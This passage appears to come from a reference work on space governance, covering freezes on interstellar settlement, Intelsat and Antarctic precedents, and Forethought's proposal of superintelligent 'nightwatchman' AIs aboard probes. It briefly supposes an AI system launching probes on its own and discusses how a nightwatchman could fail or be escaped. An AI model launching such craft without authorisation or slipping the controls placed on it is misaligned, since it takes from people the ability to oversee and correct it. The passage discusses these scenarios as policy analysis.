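An order sent at light speed one year after a probe's launch would take one year to catch the probe if it were travelling at 50% of light speed, four years at 80% and 99 years at 99%. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed to the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would arrive almost a year before the order.

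Anyone who broke an agreement by launching a probe would also have no reason to make it respond to such orders. Even a probe that responded could not return, because in Armstrong and Sandberg's designs it carries only enough fuel to stop once, but it could destroy itself or fly past its target.

Sandberg's later calculations show that a faster craft might overtake the probe on a long journey. But the people sending the faster craft would need to know where the probe was going, and on a short journey their craft would not have time to catch up. If the probe landed first and began to copy itself, the pursuing craft would find an industrial base instead of a 30-gram machine.

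A company's gains would be easier to reverse within the Solar System. Governments could make the company dismantle its collectors or share their output if they acted while they could still enforce such an order, but they could not restore an asteroid it had used up.

A ban on settlement probes has to work the first time, unlike a pledge to limit industry, which the parties can uphold by repeatedly watching each other and responding.

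### Who could break it

The United States, China and the companies that launch rockets or develop AI are the most likely to send spacecraft. An AI system might eventually send them on its own. *Interplanetary risk regulation* contrasts the two great powers that raced to the Moon with today's fast-growing set of governments and companies, and warns that existing rules may not cover all of their activities.

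Some companies already have large plans for space. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. It bought the AI developer xAI the following month. In the announcement, Elon Musk described factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher that could launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellite capacity a year. For Project Suncatcher, Google and the satellite company Planet plan to launch two prototype satellites carrying Google's AI chips by early 2027. Investors have put tens of millions of dollars into companies that hope to mine asteroids, such as AstroForge and Karman+.

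None of this would break a ban on settlement probes. Even if SpaceX added 1,000 terawatts of capacity a year, it would need nearly four billion years to capture 1% of the Sun's output. It would take less time if the factories built more factories. Building a lunar launcher would also be useful practice for building a larger one.

A government has a legal stake in its companies' launches. Besides requiring states to authorise and supervise companies, the Outer Space Treaty makes a state liable for damage from craft that it launches or that others launch from its territory (Article VII). A state also keeps jurisdiction over craft on its register (Article VIII). If an American company launches from New Zealand, both governments therefore have reason to check what it is sending up.

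These rules assume that spacecraft are launched from Earth. If a robot factory assembled a probe from asteroid metal, lawyers could dispute whether Articles VII and VIII covered it, though the government would still have a duty to supervise the company. Liability would also deter little, because settling an empty star system would not damage anyone's property.

The number of possible senders matters because one successful launch is enough to break the freeze. If two governments each have an independent 1% chance of launching despite the agreement, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. With 100 governments and companies, it is about 63% ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Real chances would not be independent, since one launch would probably provoke others, but a freeze is still safer if few organisations ever get the means to break it.

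For a freeze to hold, rivals also need to be roughly matched, or the leader can ignore the others' objections. This need for balance conflicts with one way of making AI safer. Forethought suggests that a country well ahead of its competitors in AI could slow down at the most dangerous stage. The same lead would let it break a freeze on space claims without fear of the consequences, and Forethought acknowledges that a single leader could become extremely powerful.

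AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different route, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. A joint delay might keep the two countries more evenly matched while they negotiated over space, if each could check that the other was slowing down.

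### Science as the permitted activity

Within the Solar System, a freeze could permit much more than the research that states do in Antarctica, including satellites, solar power and perhaps some mining. Unlike an Antarctic weather station, which does little to make the next station cheaper, a factory that builds factories makes everything after it cheaper, including a launch. The permitted activity would keep companies and governments involved, but it would also make the freeze cheaper to break.

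Forethought suggests that new space laws and treaties could include a clause restricting travel to other stars. The clause would either require international agreement for such travel or allow it only if others had verified that its purpose was scientific. Forethought thinks this clause could be adopted without much resistance.

The dispute over Russia's Antarctic surveys shows that an activity's purpose is difficult to verify. Checking a spacecraft's equipment might work better. A probe needs a way to slow down to settle at a star, but a research probe can take its measurements while flying past. A freeze could therefore ban braking systems, and inspectors could check for them without judging the sender's intentions.

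A probe might not need fuel to slow down, because a magnetic sail could push against a galaxy's magnetic field. Inspectors could also miss a 30-gram replicator among a tonne of instruments. Reading the probe's software would not be enough either, because a sender could pass inspection with a harmless program and transmit the orders for settlement years later. Forethought describes probes that would build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions.

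### Stopping probes at the launcher

One advantage of enforcing a freeze at the launchers is that they would probably be few, large and close to home. If inspectors wrongly refused a harmless probe, the sender could appeal and try again. People could also replace inspectors who abused their position.

AI might make the inspectors more reliable. Forethought describes how two countries could align all their military and law-enforcement AI systems with a treaty, so that neither country's AI would help to break it. For AI systems that enforce a constitution, it suggests storing copies of the original and reloading them to check whether later versions have the same goals. Two countries could do the same for a treaty on space, with AI systems that refused to operate a launcher unless both governments approved.

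Each country would have to understand the other's AI systems well enough to know what they would do. Forethought thinks future research could make this possible, at least in principle. Without that understanding, each country would have to trust its rival's software, and even a small doubt would make a launch attractive to some governments.

Launch controls also stop working once a probe has left. An inspector might approve a lawful settlement, and thousands of years later the settlers' descendants might decide to send out more probes. They would have a star to power the launch, and nobody would be close enough to stop them.

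### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that the enforcer should travel with the probe. The proposal develops an idea mentioned briefly in the space supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario. It is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

Distance is the main reason for putting the enforcer on board. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the nearest star takes more than four years. Some violations would also be so serious that punishing them afterwards would not be enough. A settlement could create suffering on an enormous scale, or trigger a physical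 process that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached, though nobody knows whether such a process is possible.

Every probe leaving the Solar System would therefore carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. On arrival, it would make sure it stayed stronger than anything else in the settlement, which might mean monitoring heavy industry and any new superintelligence. It would block prohibited activities and audit how the settlers used their computers and other resources. It would also stop new probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing.

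If people wanted, the nightwatchman could also enforce deals between distant galaxies. Someone on Earth might agree to use some resources for a purpose that a person in the Andromeda galaxy cares about, in exchange for a similar favour there. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so the person on Earth could keep the bargain for millions of years before learning that the other had cheated. A nightwatchman in each place could check that both sides complied and enforce the deal. Forethought also considers letting the nightwatchman collect taxes for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.

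Because legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen new rules, for instance after a vote, the nightwatchmen could enforce something close to the Antarctic freeze. Settlers could arrive and build without gaining title, and each nightwatchman would hand over the territory once people had agreed who should have it. As the universe expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it and falls further behind light. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe launched at 99% of light speed could reach galaxies that are now up to 13.3 billion light-years away, while light leaving today could reach about 15.4 billion. A decision sent at light speed within roughly the next two billion years could therefore still reach every galaxy where such a probe had landed, though the most distant settlements would wait billions of years for it. Until then, a machine that nobody could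 overrule locally would control the territory.

Forethought concedes that the nightwatchman would itself be a form of lock-in, and that its rules could prevent moral progress if they were too broad or too hard to change. If the rules were too narrow or too easy to change, settlers could get around them or rewrite them. The proposal may also require delaying the first launch, because Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before fixing any final version.

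A fault shared by every nightwatchman would put all the settlements at risk, because each nightwatchman would be stronger than anyone who might resist it. Engineers could reduce this risk by using several different designs, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw that lets a settlement escape control. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be well below one. If there were one nightwatchman in each of 10 billion galaxies, each would need to have less than a one-in-10-billion chance of ever failing. The chance would have to be much lower still in practice, because every settled star system would have its own nightwatchman.

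The surveillance could make life worse for people who value privacy or self-government. Forethought would limit it to the gravest dangers and leave settlers free to run everything else. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would prevent a settlement from causing terrible suffering within its own galaxy.

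Inspections at home would still be needed to check that each probe carries a genuine nightwatchman, because a state willing to break a freeze would also be willing to leave the nightwatchman out. Sending one afterwards might fail, because the settlers could outrun or overpower it. Forethought thinks the system must be ready before the first probe leaves that could win a race for space or cause a disaster on a galactic scale. It accepts that slow probes, or probes that cannot copy themselves, could safely go without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows exactly when a probe becomes dangerous enough to need one.

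Forethought says that no government today should have this kind of power. It would probably oppose a nightwatchman unless engineers can eventually provide strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow set of rules. Without a nightwatchman, inspectors at the launcher would be the only protection, and they would have to catch every unauthorised probe.

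## How long a freeze should last, and on what terms

A freeze on claims to reachable space could run indefinitely, as in Antarctica, or expire on a fixed date. It could also begin only after some agreed event, or require consent for each mission that leaves the Solar System. The choice matters most when the parties cannot agree on what should follow the freeze, because it then continues or ends by default. Under any of these terms, inspectors at a launcher would need to know which craft to stop and for how long.

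### Four ways to postpone the decision

The Antarctic Treaty is the obvious model for a freeze with no end date that its members can amend. The Guardian (2025) mentioned proposals for an "Antarctic-style, consent-based model" in space, which would still let people extract water and other things they need to survive. The AI nightwatchmen that Forethought wants to put on probes would also enforce their rules until a legitimate authority changed them.

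The philosopher William MacAskill suggests the other three designs in an August 2025 essay for Forethought. He wants major new laws and institutions to end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless lawmakers renew them. Advanced AI could make commitments enforceable forever, so he thinks people should avoid permanent commitments on questions they don't yet understand, including how to use space. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution and law therefore naturally expires after 19 years.

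Jefferson's argument that one generation cannot bind the next supports an expiry date for a division of space more clearly than one for a freeze. A permanent division would bind everyone born later, whereas a freeze leaves the choice to them. If the freeze expired after Jefferson's 19 years, the people alive then could settle claims for all later generations. An expiring lease on an asteroid would avoid this problem, because someone else could have the asteroid next, provided the leaseholder had not used it up.

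MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's term in computation, which could make sense if AI systems come to do most of the world's thinking. Suppose a freeze ended once the world had done as much computing as it would in 20 years at today's rate. If computing power doubled every year, the freeze would end in just under four years. Anyone could bring that date forward by running more computers.

A rule could instead take effect only after a stated event. MacAskill's examples are the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, and the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more readily because it would not restrict anything they do now. But if space industry doubled every year while Earth's economy stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% to 100% of Earth's economy in less than seven years. Economic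 statistics might also miss the most important growth, since a factory that only builds more factories sells nothing.

The last design is MacAskill's clause, which would require international consent for travel beyond the Solar System and for claims to resources there. He points out that the Outer Space Treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the Solar System hold vastly more resources than the Moon. He wants lawyers to consider large-scale uses of space now, partly because public discussion could set the defaults that governments later negotiate from.

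### Intelsat's interim agreement

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in this technology, and it wanted a network quickly. In August 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

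Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's bargain. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the initial rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. In return, it promised to renegotiate. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The definitive agreement of 1973 gave them better terms by capping the American share at 40%.

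Article XV of Intelsat's interim agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), kept the interim terms in force until definitive ones replaced them, with no need for renewal. Article 25 of the Antarctic protocol similarly keeps the mining ban in place until a minerals regime exists. But Intelsat's parties also had a timetable for replacing the interim terms. A committee had to report by 1 January 1969, the United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970.

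The conference opened in February 1969, but the parties only agreed on a text in May 1971, after a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. The agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. The delay favoured the United States, which had sought to make the interim period as long as possible. An expiry date might not have helped the Europeans, though, because they could not yet build a rival system and the Americans had the technology to continue alone.

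Article IX also required the eventual agreement to protect members' investments, stay open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a say in policy. Countries could similarly agree now that any final division of space must leave a share for those that cannot launch probes, and decide the size of that share later.

Two other features of Intelsat would work less well for space. Any member could leave on three months' notice, which was safe because leaving gained it little, but a state that left a space freeze would be free to launch. The United States also traded long-term influence for speed because it expected its lead to shrink. Forethought notes that a country whose lead in AI is growing may be less willing to make that trade, and the same would apply to a country that expects to be first to send probes.

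### A tenth at a time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would postpone the division of space only until superintelligence arrives. In this scenario, which the project recommends rather than predicts, superintelligent AIs answer whatever philosophical questions they can after 2040 and help governments plan humanity's future in space. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team feared auctions of galaxies would put off officials in Washington, so it moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

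According to a critic's online reply, the epilogue distributes claims to space widely and lets people sell them, so those who were rich before superintelligence end up owning far more than everyone else. In one version, 10% of resources go to people who have behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, and a staged release of 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium and so on.

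Releasing galaxies a tenth at a time leaves room to correct mistakes, but a tenth of 10 billion is still a billion. Their owners could use them to power faster probes and would have a century's head start on everyone else, so the other 90% would stay unclaimed only if someone could hold the owners back. The supplement suggests nightwatchmen for this. Also, if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the last tenth would be released only after 10 billion years. By then most of the space reachable today would be out of range, unless probes had already gone there to hold it.

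The critic would forbid people to sell, lease or borrow against their shares for a thousand years. Precedents include bans on selling organs and the rule that Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse shows what can go wrong when people can sell their shares. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the economy. The critic thinks the stakes would be higher in space, because a bigger house soon stops making its owner much happier, while a thousand galaxies could power roughly a thousand times as many years of life as one.

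The concentration of ownership would depend on the price of galaxies. Dividing 10 billion galaxies equally among about 8 billion people would give each person slightly more than one. Suppose the world's assets are worth $500 trillion and buyers are willing to spend a tenth of that on galaxies. They could buy all the galaxies at $5,000 each, but only a tenth of them at $50,000 each. A ban on sales would prevent this concentration, but it would also block useful trades, such as one between someone who cares only about the Milky Way and someone who wants as many galaxies as possible. A rule that let people swap one part of space for another, but not for money or property on Earth, would allow many of those trades.

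The critic also proposes dividing space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell, also 1,000 light-years deep, to a later competition or civic process. This would release much less at the start than the supplement's tenth, because there are perhaps 10 million stars within 1,000 light-years, about one in 100 trillion of those within reach. If a new shell opened every thousand years, settlers would not be delayed much, because a probe near light speed takes about that long to cross one. But the scheme would rule out direct flights to other galaxies, and the most distant galaxies would move out of reach long before their shells opened.

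Later rounds could also be unfair. If they gave each person an equal share, someone could make thousands of copies of himself and collect a share for each. The critic would count all the copies as one person, but that rule would be hard to apply once the copies had lived apart for centuries and wanted different things.

### When nobody can agree

Deadlock has different effects under each design, so different parties have a reason to cause it.

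| Design | If the parties deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite freeze | The freeze continues | States that are behind, and people who want nobody to leave |
| Freeze that lapses unless renewed | The freeze ends | Whoever can launch first |
| Freeze triggered by an event | It never starts, if they cannot agree that the event has happened | Whoever is growing fastest |
| Consent for each mission | The mission stays at home | States with a veto, which can demand something for their consent |
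| Interim terms, as in Intelsat | The interim terms continue | Whoever those terms favour |
| Release in stages | The rest stays frozen, if anyone can enforce this | Owners of the first share |

The default rule matters more when a decision needs more votes. Suppose 60 of 100 states want a freeze to continue and 40 want it to end.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ends unless everyone renews it | Ends |
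| Ends unless two-thirds renew it | Ends |
| Ends unless a majority renews it | Continues |
| Continues unless two-thirds vote to end it | Continues |
| Continues unless everyone votes to end it | Continues |

If a simple majority is enough, the default applies only in a tie, but if a two-thirds majority is required, it applies whenever neither side reaches that threshold. States may therefore argue over the default as hard as over the freeze itself.

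If a freeze needs renewing every 20 years and each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the freeze has a 59% chance of outlasting its first century ($0.9^5$). A known expiry date would also give states a reason to prepare their launches in advance. If one state expected the renewal to fail, its preparations could alarm the others and make failure more likely.

Alexander worries that any agreement will eventually collapse. In Astral Codex Ten, he cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, a nuclear arms treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. He also expects cheating to become easier as technology improves. He therefore wants the American and Chinese governments to get what they need from a deal on AI within a decade or two. The same advice would suit a space freeze if probes became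 cheaper and easier to hide.

But New START had an expiry date, while the Antarctic Treaty has none and has survived the war in Ukraine. The comparison is only suggestive, since nuclear arsenals matter far more to Moscow and Washington than Antarctic territory does.

Requiring renewal protects against a few states keeping a freeze in place after it has served its purpose. Even a small risk of permanent delay could be worse than a very long temporary delay. I would still choose a freeze that continues by default, because people can end a freeze that has lasted ten years too long and lose little, but nobody can recall probes launched because it ended ten years too early. This assumes that waiting does not greatly increase the danger of extinction, and that the members can still change the rules.

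### Whether the enforcer would take over

Anyone who can stop every launch can also reserve space for themselves. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects that a company, country or international project in control of superintelligence might become something like a world government. If that body also enforced the freeze, it could decide who gets space, which the freeze was supposed to leave open.

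Forethought accepts that its nightwatchmen would be a form of lock-in, but replies that people could limit the machines' powers and change the rules later. Enforcement could also vary with the danger. A few settlers avoiding their galactic taxes would do little harm, but the nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable at stopping anything that could destroy the universe.

Forethought also argues that the nightwatchmen proposal may be close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. It compares the proposal with two more drastic plans, one to fill space with a single kind of happy computation and another to let a very wise AI make all the important decisions. A freeze at the launcher would lock in less than any of the three, because nobody would have left yet and people could still replace the inspectors. However, it would protect nobody once probes were on their way.

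Aviel Parrack, who responded to a post on space governance on the Effective Altruism Forum, long opposed strong governance because he feared lock-in and tyranny. He now gives more weight to preventing catastrophe, and no longer thinks a defensive advantage for settlers would be enough. He thinks people might be able to adopt definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" and amend them later.

These replies depend on who can amend the rules. A similar issue arises in the AI Futures Project's plan for AI, under which a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide which training practices were unsafe. A critic of the plan objects that agreements are supposed to limit what powerful parties can do, not give them a better-informed way to use force. If the strongest states alone could amend a space freeze, it would protect other countries only as long as the strongest wanted it to,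 but if every country had to agree, a harmful rule might never change.

In Antarctica, no single body enforces the freeze. Each consultative party may inspect the others' stations, and governments decline to recognise new claims. In space, rivals who police each other would be less likely than a single enforcer to become tyrants, but more likely to miss a launch. The risk of tyranny is therefore greatest under the most reliable form of enforcement, a single authority with permanent power.

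One way to reduce the danger is to give the enforcer a fixed term and leave the freeze without an expiry date. Inspectors could serve for ten years, for example, and have no right to launch anything themselves. The agreement would have to name their successors in advance, or a deadlock over new inspectors would leave nobody to enforce the freeze. A fixed term would not help against inspectors who refused to leave and had the only AI capable of stopping launches. But without a freeze, the first successful launcher could gain the same kind of permanent power, with no rules to limit it.

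### A draft clause for space

The following clause is this reference's own illustration, modelled on Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. No government or organisation has proposed it.

> (1) Nothing in this agreement gives up, accepts or rejects any party's position on who may own resources in space. (2) No act that takes place while this agreement is in force is a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim to anything beyond the Solar System, even after the agreement ends. (3) No party may send beyond the Solar System, or let anyone under its jurisdiction send, a craft that can stop at another star or copy itself, unless two-thirds of the parties consent. (4) No party, counted together with the companies and AI systems under its jurisdiction, may collect more than one billionth of the Sun's output without the same consent. (5) The parties meet every ten years to negotiate a final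 settlement. This agreement remains in force until two-thirds of them adopt one.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 follow Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. The United States could continue to hold that miners own what they extract, and its opponents could continue to disagree. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on territorial claims would remain in force. Paragraph 2 would also deny legal weight to anything settlers did during the freeze, which the Outer Space Treaty does not do.

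Article IV has no equivalent of paragraphs 3 and 4. A freeze in space would need them because nobody could ignore a rival who had used up a star, the way Antarctic claimants can ignore a rival's base. The limit in paragraph 4 is slightly more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If SpaceX added 1,000 terawatts a year, as Elon Musk has described, the United States would reach that limit in about 380 years.

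If all 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty joined, 79 would have to approve a mission and 40 could block it. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto. Vetoes would make the clause easier for them to accept but a final settlement harder to reach.

A scientific probe that flew past the nearest star would need no consent, because it could neither stop nor copy itself. Its discoveries would not support a claim. But a probe that slowed down to study a planet for several years would need consent even if it was harmless, and 40 states could refuse for unrelated political reasons. MacAskill's clause could exempt it if inspectors verified its scientific purpose. The draft bases the test on a craft's equipment because purpose is so hard to prove, but this would block some good science.

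Suppose a company sends robots to the asteroid belt to mine asteroids and build more robots. The draft would allow this and leave ownership of the metal in dispute, as it is now. The stricter proposals mentioned in The Guardian might limit the company to water and other necessities, though water can also be made into rocket fuel.

If the fleet started with one gigawatt of solar power and doubled its capacity every year, it would reach the limit in paragraph 4 after about 28 years. Ten years before that, it would be using less than a thousandth of the amount allowed. One year before the limit, it would have thousands of times as much power as the world uses today, and might be too powerful for any government to stop. The limit would therefore need inspections and smaller thresholds from the start. The company could also move to a country that had not signed, so the parties would have to refuse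 to launch its equipment or buy its metal.

The power limit in paragraph 4 would stop a mass launch but not a secret launch of a single probe, which inspectors would have to catch under paragraph 3. A state collecting the maximum power allowed would need nearly 700,000 years to send probes to every galaxy using the fusion design, but it could collect enough energy in about 40 minutes to launch a single 15-tonne probe, even at 80% of light speed.

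If they missed it, paragraph 2 would deny the sender legal title to anything the probe settled, but that would matter little to settlers nobody could remove. The parties would then have to choose between keeping the freeze, which would leave the cheat as the only one expanding, and ending it, which would start a race in which the cheat had a head start. A serious treaty would have to say which they should do, and the draft does not.

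One possible penalty for launching a probe during the freeze is exclusion from the final settlement. Suppose a state expects to get a fifth of reachable space in that settlement, and the others have a 90% chance of detecting its launch. Its expected loss from launching is then 18% of reachable space. If the probe has an even chance of securing 30%, the expected gain is only 15%, so launching is not worthwhile. But if it has the same chance of securing everything, the expected gain is 50%, and the penalty would not deter a state that simply wants as much space as possible.
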